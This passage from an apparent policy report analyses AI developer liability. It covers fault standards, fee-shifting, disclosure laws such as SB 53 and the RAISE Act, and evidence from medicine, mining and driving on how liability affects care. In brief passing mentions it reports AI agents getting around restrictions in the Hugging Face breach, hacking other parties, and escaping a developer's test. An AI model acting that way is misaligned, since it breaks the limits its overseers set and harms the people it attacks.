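Legislatures can change the victim's expected gain from suing without changing the fault standard. The table shows that gain for the $300,000 injury under several reforms, assuming that the developer's costs are also $150,000.

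| Reform | Strict liability | Negligence | Recklessness |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | $120,000 | $30,000 | −$60,000 |
| The loser pays both sides' costs | $240,000 | $60,000 | −$120,000 |
| A victim who wins recovers her costs | $255,000 | $120,000 | −$15,000 |
| Early disclosure halves her costs | $195,000 | $105,000 | $15,000 |
| Twenty victims share $1 million of costs | $220,000 | $130,000 | $40,000 |

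The common European rule that the loser pays both sides' legal costs would help victims who were already likely to win and hurt the rest. One-way fee-shifting, which lets only victims recover their costs, is more generous to them, but a victim who must prove recklessness still would not sue, because she would recover nothing in the 70 per cent of cases that she loses. Reforms that lower her costs help her whether she wins or loses.

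Fee-shifting matters most for small claims, because few lawyers would take a $5,000 case without it. New Jersey's bill A5607 would let users sue over violations of its privacy and operational rules and recover attorney fees plus the greater of their actual damages or $5,000 per violation, according to the National Law Review.

New disclosure rules would help victims less in the United States than in much of Europe, because American courts already order extensive disclosure once a case is under way. In the copyright suit that *The New York Times* filed against OpenAI in December 2023, a judge ordered the company to hand over 20 million anonymised ChatGPT conversations. But the order came in November 2025, after nearly two years of litigation by plaintiffs with far more money than an injured individual would have. Victims would gain more from records they could see before suing. California's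 SB 53 requires large developers to report critical safety incidents to the state, but exempts those reports from the state's public records law.

Earlier disclosure would also burden careful developers, who would have to produce documents for people with weak claims and might pay to settle those claims instead. A judge could limit this burden by ordering developers to produce only a few specified records at first, such as the logs of one agent and the test results for one model.

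Shifting the burden of proof raises the victim's chance of winning but doesn't lower her costs. The EU's presumptions about defect and causation work this way. According to Leake & Andersson's *Product Liability Claims Against AI Developers*, the AI LEAD Act would also let a court infer a defect from circumstantial evidence without proof of a specific flaw. Shifting the burden can have a large effect on whether a victim sues when her expected award is close to the cost of suing. If a recklessness law made the developer disprove recklessness, and that raised the victim's chance of winning from 30 to 55 per cent, her claim would be worth $165,000 and she would sue.

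Class actions let victims share the cost of suing, but they suit only some AI injuries. American courts rarely allow them for personal injuries, because causation and damages differ from one victim to the next. They better suit a thousand customers who each lost $200 to the same faulty AI agent. But those customers may have accepted an arbitration clause that bars class actions. The Supreme Court held in *AT&T Mobility v. Concepcion* (2011) that federal law generally protects such clauses, even when about $30 is in dispute. The AI LEAD Act would bar terms that waive users' rights or limit where they can sue, and Senator Blackburn's draft has a similar ban, according to Barnes & Thornburg's *Proposed Senate Bill Could Bring Sweeping Changes To AI Liability* (2026). For deaths and injuries, coordinating separate suits before one judge is a more practical way to share costs, as is happening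 in San Francisco with the ChatGPT cases. The families can then use the same documents and some of the same experts.

AI could make suing cheaper. Amir and colleagues imagine a passenger whom an airline owes $50 for a cancelled flight. A lawyer would charge $500, so he gives up or accepts very little. An AI adviser that cost $10 would make his claim worth pursuing, provided that its mistakes did not cost him more. Courts have already penalised people for citing precedents that AI invented. In the $300,000 example, a victim with a 30 per cent chance of winning would sue if AI cut her costs from $150,000 to below $90,000. The developer's lawyers would have the same tools and might respond by filing more motions.

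### Enforcement by governments

A public enforcer can bring one case over many harms that no individual would sue over. State consumer protection laws generally let an attorney general sue over a misleading or unfair practice without proving each customer's loss or that the company meant to mislead anyone. Axios reports that more than a dozen attorneys general have asked OpenAI to preserve documents about the Hugging Face breach. Those documents could help private plaintiffs later.

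Two federal bills would add to these powers. The AI LEAD Act would let federal and state attorneys general sue alongside private victims, according to a summary on the Senate Judiciary Committee's website. The Hawley–Murphy bill would let them go to court to block hacking offences by operators and developers, as MeriTalk's *Hawley, Murphy Introduce Bipartisan Bill to Hold AI Agents Liable for Hacking* explains. An injunction could stop a dangerous agent from injuring more people, but it would not compensate those already injured.

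Public enforcement is limited by officials' budgets and their willingness to act. Ryan Clarkson, whose firm has sued several AI providers, told Axios that firms like his can serve almost as "private attorneys general" while Washington is deadlocked. His firm is limited too, because it has to choose cases that pay.

The Trump administration prefers liability under existing law to new safety rules. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent told Congress in September that the best guarantee of safety is that "the creators are liable for what they build and generate" (Stanciuc, 2026, *Trump's AI liability push leaves rogue-agent blame unclear*). But Eastland (2026), in *Trump's AI Liability Push Opens Blame Game for Models Gone Rogue*, finds few precedents on who pays for a rogue agent's damage or how careful a developer has to be. A White House task force warned developers on 9 October that it would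 not tolerate late notification of incidents or a failure to remedy harm. The warning did not specify any consequences, and it gives victims nothing they can use in court.

### AB 316 and the CLAIM Act

AB 316 added section 1714.46 to California's Civil Code, which bans defendants from blaming an AI system's autonomy. It removes an argument that might have confused a jury or prolonged a case, but a court could already reject it by asking what the company's people had done. Even if the law raised the victim's chance of winning under a recklessness rule by 10 percentage points, to 40 per cent, her $300,000 claim would have an expected value of $120,000 and she would not sue.

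The Clear Liability for Artificial Intelligence Misconduct (CLAIM) Act would do more. Representative Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, released it as a discussion draft on 7 October 2026, according to Targeted News Service. Wu (2026), in *Democrat rolls out AI liability proposal*, describes it as making it easier for third parties to sue developers over harm that the developers' agents cause. Stanciuc reports that developers would be responsible even if they had taken reasonable care. In these respects the draft resembles Rhode Island's SB 358. The draft would also address a gap that Weil described to Bloomberg, in which an agent does something that would be a crime for a human "and yet no one could be liable under current law".

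In the first table, such a rule would move the victim from the negligence row to the strict liability row. Her expected gain from suing would rise from $30,000 to $120,000, or higher if she no longer needed experts on reasonable care. The rule would also help people with losses between about $167,000 and $250,000, who would not sue if they had to prove negligence. People with smaller losses would still need some way to share or recover the costs of suing. A company in RubyGems' position would still have to find out whose agents had attacked it.

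## Whether a knowledge requirement discourages safety testing

A victim who has to prove what a developer knew will often find the best evidence in the developer's own safety tests. Ford's crash tests of the Pinto showed that its fuel tank could rupture in a low-speed rear collision. A boy who suffered severe burns in such a crash later sued, and the tests helped persuade a jury to award punitive damages. A California appeals court upheld $3.5 million of that award in *Grimshaw v. Ford Motor Co.* (1981). If a company is liable only for dangers it knew about, every test can create evidence against it, so the company may save money by not testing.

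### A test the company would skip

Suppose a developer's new model has a 10 per cent chance of containing a flaw that would do $100 million of harm to strangers. A $2 million test would reveal the flaw, and a $20 million fix would remove it. Suppose also that victims recover everything the law allows.

Without the test, the expected harm is $10 million, so a $20 million fix is not worth installing without knowing whether it is needed. With the test, the expected cost is $4 million, made up of $2 million for the test and $2 million for the one-in-ten chance of needing the fix. The test therefore saves society $6 million.

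| Rule | Developer's expected cost without the test | Expected cost with the test | Does it test? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Actual knowledge | Nothing | $4 million | No |
| Negligence, judged only on what the developer knew | Nothing | $4 million | No |
| Negligence, where skipping the test is itself careless | $10 million | $4 million | Yes |
| Strict liability | $10 million | $4 million | Yes |

The effect of a recklessness rule is less clear. A developer that has estimated the risk of harm at 10 per cent and releases the model without spending $2 million to check is arguably reckless, but one that never estimated the risk probably isn't. The rule can therefore discourage a company from even asking whether it needs the test.

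Companies also have commercial reasons to test. If the test brought in more than $4 million of extra business, the developer would run it under any liability rule. Testing is least likely to bring in that much when the danger mainly affects people other than customers, since customers have less reason to ask about it.

### Incentives to learn about risk

In *Liability and the Incentive to Obtain Information about Risk*, Shavell (1992) asked whether liability leads people to find out how dangerous their activities are before they decide how careful to be. He found that strict liability gives them the right incentive to do so. In the example, testing saves the developer the same $6 million that it saves society.

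Under negligence, his answer depends on how courts define it. If courts treat a failure to investigate as careless, or set the standard of care as if the company had investigated properly, the company learns the right amount. Under other versions of the rule, it may learn too little or too much.

Developers could also test too much. Bajtelsmit and Thistle (2014), in *Liability, Insurance and the Incentive to Obtain Information About Risk*, recount an argument by Louis Kaplow and Shavell that negligence can make information too valuable, because a company that takes due care escapes all liability. Suppose the $20 million fix only reduced the harm from $100 million to $60 million, and courts required it in every flawed model, whether or not the developer knew of the flaw. Before the cost of the test, finding out whether a model was flawed would be worth $2 million to society but $8 million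 to the developer. The developer would avoid $10 million of expected damages by spending an expected $2 million on the fix, and victims would bear the remaining harm.

Under a negligence standard, courts also have to notice that a test is missing. Shavell points out in his 2005 survey that such a standard cannot include precautions that courts cannot observe, such as how often a driver checks the mirror, whereas strict liability still encourages them. A court can find out whether a developer ran a standard hacking evaluation, but it will struggle to tell how hard the testers tried to make the model misbehave or how closely anyone read the results.

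Bajtelsmit and Thistle show that when insurance is available, a company may not benefit from learning about a risk under either strict liability or negligence. If it discovers that its product is dangerous, it faces higher costs, but if it stays ignorant, it can insure at a price based on the average risk. A company that strongly dislikes uncertainty may prefer that price, even if learning would save it money on average. In the example, though, it would have to prefer paying $10 million for certain to a gamble costing $4 million on average. That seems unlikely for a large developer, unless a bad result would threaten the whole business.

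*Mandatory Versus Voluntary Disclosure of Product Risks* (Polinsky and Shavell, 2010) studies the related choice between requiring firms to publish what they learn about their products and letting them decide. In their model, a firm can pay to find out how dangerous its product is. If disclosure is voluntary, the firm publishes good results and hides bad ones. Customers become suspicious when a firm publishes nothing, but they cannot tell whether it hid a bad result or never tested. Mandatory disclosure stops firms from hiding bad results, so fewer firms test.

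Either policy can be better for society. Under mandatory disclosure, customers learn everything the firms know, but the firms know less than they would without it. In one version of the model, where demand falls in a straight line as the price rises, a test under mandatory disclosure is worth exactly half as much to the firm as to society.

Those results assume that firms are not liable for injuries. They are essentially the same under negligence, because firms in the model take due care and so never pay damages. Under strict liability, customers expect compensation however dangerous the product is, so it no longer matters whether disclosure is mandatory. Firms still gain from testing, because knowing their likely damages helps them set prices. Polinsky and Shavell find that this incentive can be too weak or too strong, but they expect it to be too weak in most cases because a seller keeps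 only part of the benefit of better information. If customers can protect themselves, such as by taking a drug with food, a strictly liable firm also has a reason to publish bad results, because it pays for the injuries that customers fail to avoid.

Polinsky and Shavell modeled mandatory disclosure rather than a knowledge requirement, but the two are alike in one respect, which is that a bad test result costs the firm money. The potential victims in their model are customers, who can refuse to buy. A knowledge requirement may discourage testing even more when the victims are strangers. A firm that skips a test in the disclosure model gives up the extra sales that a good result would bring, but an AI developer gains few sales by proving that its system is safe for people who don't use it.

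### How the law treats deliberate ignorance

Courts have long refused to let people escape liability by deliberately avoiding knowledge. In *Global-Tech Appliances v. SEB* (2011), a Hong Kong company had copied a rival's deep fryer and then asked a lawyer to check for patents without mentioning the copying. The US Supreme Court held that inducing someone to infringe a patent requires knowledge of the infringement, but that wilful blindness counts as knowledge. To be wilfully blind, a defendant must believe there is a high probability that a fact exists and take deliberate actions to avoid learning of it. The Court said that recklessness and negligence were not enough.

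Both conditions limit how much the doctrine can encourage safety testing. The test in the example is worth running whenever the chance of a flaw is between 2.5 and 90 per cent. (Above that, it is cheaper to install the fix without checking.) A developer that puts the chance at 10 per cent does not believe a flaw is highly probable, so it can skip a very worthwhile test without being wilfully blind. Cancelling a planned test to avoid the result would probably count as deliberate action, but never thinking of the test would not. *Global-Tech* was a patent case, and state courts deciding injury claims may define wilful blindness differently.

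Organisations can also avoid unwelcome facts without anyone deciding to. *Catastrophic Liability* (Kierans, Rittichier and colleagues, 2025) cites a study that found "strategic overlooking of 'uncomfortable knowledge'" in Japan's nuclear industry before the Fukushima disaster, even though the industry formally complied with safety procedures. The paper warns that AI developers could repeat the pattern with powerful models used only inside the company, where regulators cannot see them. Its proposed remedies include written reasons for accepting risks and independent safety boards with the power to halt development.

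A knowledge requirement would reward this kind of overlooking, but the Japanese case does not show that such a requirement causes it. Japan's nuclear operators were already strictly liable, with no cap on damages. Changing the fault standard may therefore not be enough to make a company confront bad news.

Legislators can instead write a rule that covers what the defendant should have known, but whether it requires testing may depend on the wording. Under the Second Restatement of Torts, a person who "should know" something may have a duty to find it out, while a person with "reason to know" only has to draw reasonable conclusions from information they already have. The AI Agent Accountability Act uses "had reason to know" for developers, so a court that followed the Restatement might not require them to run new tests. This matters more for dangers that nobody has reported yet than for hacking,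 since the break-ins of 2026 gave developers enough warning of that risk.

A duty to test addresses the problem most directly. In *Borel v. Fibreboard* (1973), a federal appeals court held asbestos manufacturers to the knowledge of an expert and said they had to test their products, so they could not use ignorance as a defense. Regulators can also require particular tests, although a fixed list leaves gaps. Polinsky and Shavell note that American bicycle makers must test their brakes for a 150-pound rider but not a heavier one, and that mattress makers must test for fire resistance but not for toxic smoke. A list of AI tests would probably go out of date much faster than lists for products like these.

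Another option is to keep test results out of court. In 2005, Congress gave similar protection to certain reports that hospitals send to patient safety organisations. For AI, this would remove developers' fear that tests create evidence against them. But if victims had to prove knowledge, it could also remove the only evidence they had. It would hurt victims much less under strict liability, where they wouldn't have to prove knowledge.

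### What SB 53, the RAISE Act and SB 315 put on record

California's SB 53 makes it harder for a large developer to avoid learning about catastrophic risks. When it releases a new frontier model, the developer must publish a summary of its risk assessments, including the results and the role of any outside evaluators. It must also regularly send the state summaries of how it has assessed catastrophic risk from models it uses internally, and report critical safety incidents within 15 days of discovering them. The law prohibits false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk, so a developer that hides a bad result in a reassuring summary risks breaking the law.

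New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect on 1 January 2027, will also require developers to publish safety frameworks and report incidents within 72 hours. Illinois's SB 315 will require annual audits, and a manager who has received an auditor's warning will find it hard to deny knowing about the problem.

None of the three laws gives victims a right to sue for violations. In California, only the attorney general can seek the penalties for breaking the transparency rules, although employees can sue if the company retaliates against them for reporting a danger. New York also leaves enforcement to the state. Victims can still bring ordinary tort claims and use the published documents as evidence. SB 53's public-records exemption for incident reports does not by itself prevent a court from ordering the developer to produce its own copy.

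These laws weaken the incentive to stay ignorant without removing it. Suppose the developer in the example had promised the $2 million test in its published framework. Testing has an expected cost of $4 million, and SB 53 caps the penalty at $1 million per violation. Under a knowledge requirement, the developer could therefore still save $3 million by breaking its promise. The broken promise would help a victim prove negligence, but it would not show that the developer knew of the flaw.

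SB 53 also leaves much of the testing to the developer, which writes its own framework. The deadline for reporting an incident starts when the developer discovers it, so a company with poor monitoring will have less to report. The law's definition of catastrophic risk covers only risks of more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion of damage, so a developer could comply fully without ever testing how its chatbot responds to a suicidal teenager.

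### Whether published evaluations prove knowledge

On one view, a knowledge requirement is less of an obstacle in AI cases because the defendant has already published much of the proof. AI developers publish far more about the dangers of their products than most manufacturers do. Many release long reports on what a new model did in safety tests, including the tests it failed. OpenAI's account of the Hugging Face breach gave the month when its staff first noticed agents getting around restrictions. By contrast, in suits over tobacco, the painkiller Vioxx and Guidant's heart devices, the parties disputed, among other things, whether the companies had kept quiet about risks they knew of.

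Kierans and colleagues make a similar point about negligence. They argue that a company that publicly acknowledges catastrophic risks and commits to safety standards strengthens the case for treating those standards as reasonable care. For example, voluntary guidance from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology suggests having a plan to halt a system that poses unacceptable risks. Kierans and colleagues think developers without such a plan may already be breaching their duty of care.

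They also argue that thorough records reduce the liability of responsible developers. That is true if the records show the company acted on what it found. But under a knowledge requirement, a record of a danger the company left alone is the evidence a victim needs, and a company cannot be sure before it runs a test that any problem it finds will be cheap to fix.

How much a published warning proves about a developer's knowledge depends largely on how specific it is. In 2023 the heads of several leading developers signed a statement comparing the risk of extinction from AI to pandemics and nuclear war. That statement would do almost nothing to show that they knew a particular model gave lethal advice about medicines. In *Twitter v. Taamneh* (2023), the family of a man killed in a terrorist attack argued that social media companies had knowingly helped the Islamic State, because they knew its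 supporters used their platforms. The Supreme Court likewise found this general awareness insufficient without a closer connection to the attack.

A test result is much better evidence of knowledge. Ford did not know which Pinto would burn, but its tests identified the fault and the kind of crash that would expose it. A report that a model broke into a simulated hospital network in eight of ten attempts would show that the developer knew about a specific capability. *Walters v. OpenAI* is a weaker guide because defamation depends on what the publisher knew about one particular statement, whereas a claim about a dangerous design could depend on what the developer knew about the design.

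Even so, some courts may require knowledge that a particular person would be harmed. Suppose tests show that a chatbot gives dangerous advice in one conversation in 10,000, and users have 50 million conversations with it a year. The developer can predict about 5,000 dangerous answers a year without knowing who will receive them. The Third Restatement advises against treating such statistical certainty as intent. By its reasoning, a company that starts a huge construction project does not intend the injuries it knows some workers will suffer. A court could still call the chatbot's developer reckless if it could have fixed the problem cheaply. But if a statute required knowledge that a particular person would be harmed, the developer would probably escape liability, however detailed its published test results were.

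Developers have also been publishing these results under laws that generally let victims sue for negligence, and evidence of careful testing can help defend against those suits. If victims instead had to prove that a company knew of the danger, its lawyers would have a reason to recommend fewer tests and vaguer reports. SB 53 limits how far a large developer could follow that advice on catastrophic risks, but not on the smaller dangers behind most current lawsuits over deaths and self-harm.

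## What happened to safety when liability rules changed in other fields

No study appears to have measured how a fault standard changes AI developers' behaviour. Many of the relevant laws are new or still bills, and developers rarely disclose what they spend on safety or which releases they cancelled. Recent research on AI liability has looked at other questions. *Blaming the Machine, Billing the Victim?* (2026), for example, reports an experiment on how 199 mock jurors divide the blame for harm involving generative AI.

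Theory is also inconclusive. *Market Incentives for AI Safety Investment* (2026) models a developer that sells access to its model to other companies. Making the developer liable gives it a reason to invest in safety, but it also lowers everyone's profits, which leaves less to invest. On balance, safety investment rises if it can greatly reduce the cost of accidents, and falls otherwise. In one version of the model, the developer charges higher access fees and nobody's safety investment changes.

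The best available evidence comes from fields such as medicine, mining and driving, where legislatures changed the rules and researchers could measure what happened next. Most of these studies compare places that changed their law with places that did not. If injuries rose 10 per cent in the first group and 4 per cent in the second, the researchers attribute the extra 6 percentage points to the law. This inference is valid only if injuries would have changed at the same rate in both groups had the law stayed the same.

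### Emergency rooms in three states

The closest test of a higher fault standard took place in American emergency rooms. Texas in 2003, and Georgia and South Carolina in 2005, stopped holding emergency doctors liable for ordinary negligence. Texas required "willful and wanton negligence" and the other two states required gross negligence. Lawyers generally treat these as the same standard, according to extracts from the main study quoted in *Will malpractice reform prevent "defensive medicine"?*, a commentary from the doctors' campaign group PNHP. A patient typically had to show what this report calls recklessness, meaning that the doctor was actually aware that serious injury was likely and went ahead regardless.

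Texas kept the ordinary standard of proof, according to the statute reproduced in *Texas Liability Reform Legislation* by the American College of Emergency Physicians (ACEP). Georgia required the higher standard of clear and convincing evidence, according to the text ACEP published.

*The Effect of Malpractice Reform on Emergency Department Care* (Waxman, Greenberg and colleagues, 2014) compared hospitals in these states with hospitals in neighbouring states. The data came from Medicare, the federal insurance programme mainly for people over 65, and covered a 5 per cent sample of patients whose treatment it paid for service by service. The sample included about 3.9 million visits to 1,166 hospitals from 1997 to 2011, according to The Hospitalist's *Malpractice reform failed to curb defensive medicine in the ED*.

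Legislators had hoped that doctors who no longer feared lawsuits would order fewer unnecessary tests. Waxman and colleagues compared three outcomes in each state: the use of CT and MRI scans, the charge per visit and the share of patients admitted to hospital. Eight of the nine comparisons showed no detectable fall. In the ninth, charges per visit in Georgia fell by 3.6 per cent (95 per cent confidence interval 0.9 to 6.2 per cent). Either Georgia's stricter standard of proof or chance might explain the difference. If the reforms had no effect, nine independent tests would produce at least one result this strong about 9 per cent of the time.

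Although the reforms failed, lawyers did respond to them. Malpractice claims of all kinds fell by 60 per cent in Texas and payments by 70 per cent, but Texas also capped damages in 2003, and there are no separate figures for emergency care. In ED Legal Letter's *Some Plaintiffs Face Higher Burden of Proof*, the Texas lawyer and cardiologist Brant Mittler says that his practice now turns down emergency cases, including ones in which the patient died. He had taken one to trial for a woman with a shattered ankle. The doctor admitted negligence on the stand but denied gross negligence, and the jury found for the doctor in less than an hour.

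Arlo Weltge, an emergency doctor in Houston, told the same newsletter that the law had improved care. He no longer feels he has to scan every child with a bumped head, which spares some of them the radiation. Waxman's team would have missed this change because hardly any Medicare patients are children.

The more important limitation for AI is that Waxman and colleagues measured how much care patients received, not how often doctors injured them. A doctor may order the same scan as before and read it less attentively. The result is still mildly reassuring for supporters of a recklessness standard, since scans are a precaution and doctors did not cut back on them. But Medicare pays for each scan, so hospitals would have lost income by ordering fewer, whereas most safety work costs an AI developer money.

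No later study appears to have counted injuries to emergency patients under the new standard.

### Nursing homes during the pandemic

During the COVID-19 pandemic, most American states protected nursing homes from negligence suits. The immunity laws that the law firm Goodwin (2020) described to its clients all excluded gross negligence and reckless or intentional misconduct. These laws therefore changed the fault standard in roughly the way that a safe harbour for AI developers would. New York's law went further and excused harm caused by staff shortages, according to the Petrie-Flom Center (2020) at Harvard Law School.

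Jill Horwitz and colleagues examined all 13,205 nursing homes that reported data between January 2018 and March 2023. About 86 per cent had received immunity from liability. Total staff hours in those homes fell by 2.5 per cent relative to the others, or nearly eight hours a day in an average home, according to CIDRAP's *Nursing-home study finds reduced staffing in those in states giving them immunity*. Hours of care from nursing assistants, who do most of the washing, feeding and lifting, fell by 2 per cent per resident. Hours worked by registered nurses, who often do administrative work, did not change.

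Eight hours a day is about five minutes per resident. Part of the fall in staff hours may also have been a response to having fewer residents, since hours per resident fell by only 1.2 per cent.

These figures are harder to trust than similar ones from a normal year because they come from the pandemic. The states that granted immunity may have had worse outbreaks or more severe labour shortages, and the comparison group was small. Horwitz and colleagues also could not measure whether residents suffered. David Zingmond, one of the researchers, says in UCLA Health's *Nursing home staffing declined in states that protected facilities* that the team would like to study this next.

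Even so, the result is consistent with the one from emergency rooms. An extra scan brings a hospital money, while an extra nursing assistant costs a nursing home money and may bring in none. Removing the threat of a negligence suit should therefore affect the nursing home more.

### Capping damages or removing liability altogether

Many more studies concern limits on what patients can recover, the most common being a cap on damages for losses such as pain and grief. Caps and requiring proof of more serious fault both reduce expected liability, so evidence about one is relevant to the other. But a careless doctor still owes something under a cap and may owe nothing under a recklessness rule.

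Zabinski and Black (2022), in *The deterrent effect of tort law*, used 22 measures of preventable injury in hospitals to compare five states that capped malpractice damages between 2003 and 2005 (Florida, Georgia, Illinois, South Carolina and Texas) with 26 states that did not. According to Needleman (2022), in *The California Malpractice Cap on Noneconomic Losses*, they estimated that preventable injuries rose by 16 per cent after the caps, while malpractice payouts per doctor fell by 31 per cent.

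Those five states include the three that had raised the fault standard for emergency care, so the higher standard could have caused some of the extra injuries. It probably did not cause a large share, because the measures cover patients admitted to hospital and that standard applied mainly to emergency treatment.

In a 2015 review for Jotwell, a site where law professors discuss new scholarship, Nora Freeman Engstrom gave several reasons to be cautious about an earlier version of the paper. The injury counts come from hospital billing records, which miss many injuries. Some other change in those states could have been the real cause. She was also surprised that caps would matter so much, since most doctors carry insurance whose price hardly depends on their record.

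Other researchers have mostly not found such an effect. *How Does Tort Reform Affect Health Care Delivery?* (Courtemanche and Garuccio, 2026) reviewed more than 100 pieces of evidence on malpractice reform and concluded that damage caps generally did not leave patients worse off. In a 2020 review of 37 studies, Michelle Mello and colleagues found that greater liability risk usually had no statistically significant link with better care.

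Needleman objects that many studies in the 2020 review were too small to detect a realistic effect, and that a statistically insignificant result doesn't show there was no effect. He says the estimates in all but one of the malpractice reform studies were consistent with weaker liability leading to worse care. Courtemanche and Garuccio accept his general point about imprecise results.

The two sides may also have measured different things. Earlier studies often counted deaths, or looked only at the period just after a reform. The additional injuries that Zabinski and Black found were not fatal, and care deteriorated gradually. A 16 per cent rise is probably too high as a general estimate, since it comes from five states and most other work found less. But studies of death rates cannot rule out an increase in nonfatal injuries.

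#### Patients who could not sue

*Defensive Medicine* (Frakes and Gruber, 2019) examines what happens when liability is removed entirely rather than capped. Active-duty members of the American armed forces could not sue over negligent treatment at a military hospital, but their spouses and children could, and everyone could sue over treatment at a civilian hospital. When the military closed hospitals on some bases, patients had to go elsewhere for reasons unrelated to their health, which helped Frakes and Gruber separate the effect of immunity from differences between patients.

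Immunity reduced spending on hospital stays by about 5 per cent, with no measurable harm to patients. Frakes and Gruber call the evidence suggestive.

Pay may be one reason these military doctors cut back on tests when emergency doctors in Texas did not. Military doctors earn a salary, so they lose no income by ordering fewer tests.

The military study is the best evidence for the view that fear of lawsuits causes waste. It also shows that professionals can stay careful when the patient they are treating cannot sue. However, military doctors still answered to superiors and had medical licences and reputations to protect. They also treated soldiers and their families in the same hospitals, where it would have been difficult to be careful with one group and careless with the other.

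#### Changing what counts as careful

Legislatures and courts can also change how much care negligence law requires. American courts once judged doctors by local custom, but many states later adopted a national standard. The change raised the required level of care where local doctors had been doing less than the national norm and lowered it where they had been doing more.

*Does Medical Malpractice Law Improve Health Care Quality?* (Frakes and Jena, 2014) examines what happened to health care quality when the legal standard for doctors became stricter or looser. It measures quality by deaths in hospital from selected conditions, avoidable hospital stays, cancer screening and injuries to mothers during childbirth. Quality rose substantially where the standard became stricter, but did not fall where it became looser. Caps on damages made little difference. Frakes and Jena think this is because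 malpractice law usually requires doctors only to do what other doctors already do, so larger damages would not require them to do anything new.

If the same is true of AI developers, what negligence requires could matter as much as the choice between negligence and recklessness. Developers' behavior may change little if courts compare them only with their competitors, but it may change a lot if a court demands a particular test or a statute lists what careful developers do. Quality did not fall when the standard for doctors was lowered, which gives some support to relaxing the law. But the doctors in that study were still liable for negligence, under a standard that required somewhat less of them.

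### When the law stopped asking about fault

The change most like a move to strict liability came early in the twentieth century, when American states adopted workers' compensation. Previously, an injured worker had to prove that the employer was negligent, and often lost if he had been careless himself or if a fellow worker had caused the accident. Under the new laws, employers paid for nearly all workplace injuries regardless of fault, but they paid only part of the worker's lost wages and medical costs.

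Price Fishback (1987), in *Liability Rules and Accident Prevention in the Workplace*, found that deaths in coal mines rose after reforms made employers pay for accidents far more often, a change that might be expected to reduce accidents. James Chelius (1976), in *Liability for Industrial Accidents*, had found that deaths from machinery fell after the same kind of reform.

The difference probably lies in who could prevent the accident. A factory owner could fit a guard to a machine. Coal miners worked in separate underground rooms, often far from any supervisor. Many were paid by the ton, and propping up the roof took time away from digging. Once miners could count on some compensation, they had slightly less reason to spend that time, and supervising them more closely would have been expensive for the mine owner. As in the earlier discussion of careless victims, the miners' reduced care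 seems to have outweighed the employer's stronger incentive to prevent accidents.

No-fault car insurance, which some states adopted in the 1970s, changed incentives in the opposite direction from workers' compensation, although the two sound similar. Under no-fault laws, people injured in a crash file claims with their own insurer and can sue the driver who hit them only if the injury is serious enough. This reduced what careless drivers, or their insurers, had to pay.

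Alma Cohen and Rajeev Dehejia estimated in *The Effect of Automobile Insurance and Accident Liability Laws on Traffic Fatalities* (2004) that no-fault laws raised traffic deaths by about 6 per cent, using data from all 50 states and the District of Columbia from 1970 to 1998. Theirs is one of nearly a dozen results. Engstrom recounts in Jotwell that some researchers found marked increases in deaths after New Zealand and Quebec abolished lawsuits over car accidents, while others found no effect in American states. Drivers already have a strong reason to avoid crashes because they may die in them, whereas an AI developer's staff face no comparable danger from most of the accidents their model might cause.

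A public fund that compensated people harmed by AI and barred them from suing would resemble no-fault car insurance more than strict liability. It could help victims greatly, but it could also remove the developer's financial reason to protect them, unless the developer's contributions rose with the harm it caused.

The toxic waste laws that states passed in the 1980s and 1990s offer a clearer comparison, because the victims could do little to prevent a chemical spill. Some states made polluters strictly liable for cleaning up hazardous sites, and others required proof of negligence. Anna Alberini and David Austin (1999), in *Strict Liability as a Deterrent in Toxic Waste Management*, compared accidental spills under the two kinds of law. The results varied with the chemical and the size of the companies involved, so strict liability did not reliably reduce spills.

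States may have adopted strict liability because they already had a serious pollution problem, which would make the rule look worse than it was. Companies can also respond to strict liability by leaving dangerous work to small firms that could not pay for a disaster. Alberini and Austin explored this possibility in a second paper, *Accidents Waiting to Happen* (2002).

When an AI agent escapes from its developer's own test, the evidence from factories is a better guide than the evidence from mines, because the developer controls nearly every precaution. The mining evidence is more relevant when a business connects an agent to its accounts and decides how closely to watch it.

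### Experiments on liability and care

Other things change when laws do, so some researchers have tested liability rules on volunteers. In *Relative performance of liability rules* (2014), Vera Angelova and colleagues compared strict liability, negligence and no liability by having people play a company that could pay to make an accident less likely. If the accident happened, the loss fell on somebody else.

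Strict liability and negligence worked equally well, as the basic economic model predicts. Both led to more investment in safety than no liability did. But the increase was much smaller than theory predicted, mainly because many people paid for safety even when they weren't liable for the harm. The simple model used in earlier sections assumes that a developer cares only about its own costs, so it probably exaggerates the law's effect.

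It is hard to know how much of this goodwill people would show when working for a company. A volunteer in a laboratory gives up a small sum and is accountable to nobody, while a manager who delays a release may give up many millions of dollars of other people's money and lose customers to a rival that did not wait. But a company that expects years of bad publicity after an accident has a selfish reason to be careful that a volunteer lacks.

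A survey experiment suggests that individuals may not respond to tort law. In *Does Tort Law Deter Individuals?*, Jonathan Cardi, Randall Penfield and Albert Yoon (2012) asked more than 700 first-year law students how likely they would be to do various risky things. Each student was randomly given one of four versions of the survey, which differed only in the legal consequences. The prospect of criminal punishment made students much less willing to take the risk, but the prospect of paying damages had no statistically significant effect.

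The students were predicting their own behaviour in imaginary situations, and they had no lawyer to warn them or insurer to raise their premiums. A large developer has both, and it can expect to be sued repeatedly. The result may better predict how an individual engineer decides whether to report something odd. The company would pay any damages, so the fault standard will affect that engineer only if managers enforce it through rules, bonuses or the threat of dismissal.

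### Demanding early evidence of what a company knew

The studies so far provide little evidence about how companies respond when victims must prove a guilty state of mind. American securities law provides some. Investors who sue over false statements about a company's finances must generally prove that the company knew the statements were false or was reckless about their truth.

In 1995 Congress kept that fault standard but made it harder to start a case. The Private Securities Litigation Reform Act requires the investors' first complaint to contain specific facts that create a "strong inference" of the required state of mind. Investors usually cannot obtain the company's documents until a judge decides that the complaint is good enough.

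With the Private Securities Litigation Reform Act, Congress wanted to stop lawyers who hoped for a quick settlement from filing weak suits whenever a share price fell. In *The Screening Effect of the Private Securities Litigation Reform Act*, Stephen Choi, Karen Nelson and Adam Pritchard (2009) used suits filed before the Act to work out which kinds of claims it discouraged. They found no evidence that it discouraged the kinds that had settled for very little. The kinds that had brought substantial settlements did become less likely, particularly where there was no obvious sign of fraud.

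An obvious sign might be that the company had already corrected its accounts or that regulators were investigating it. The requirement therefore favoured victims whose case someone else had already uncovered. A similar rule for AI would mostly protect developers whose failures were not yet public. Victims could sue more easily over the Hugging Face breach, which OpenAI described in a long published account, than over an accident that a developer never acknowledged.

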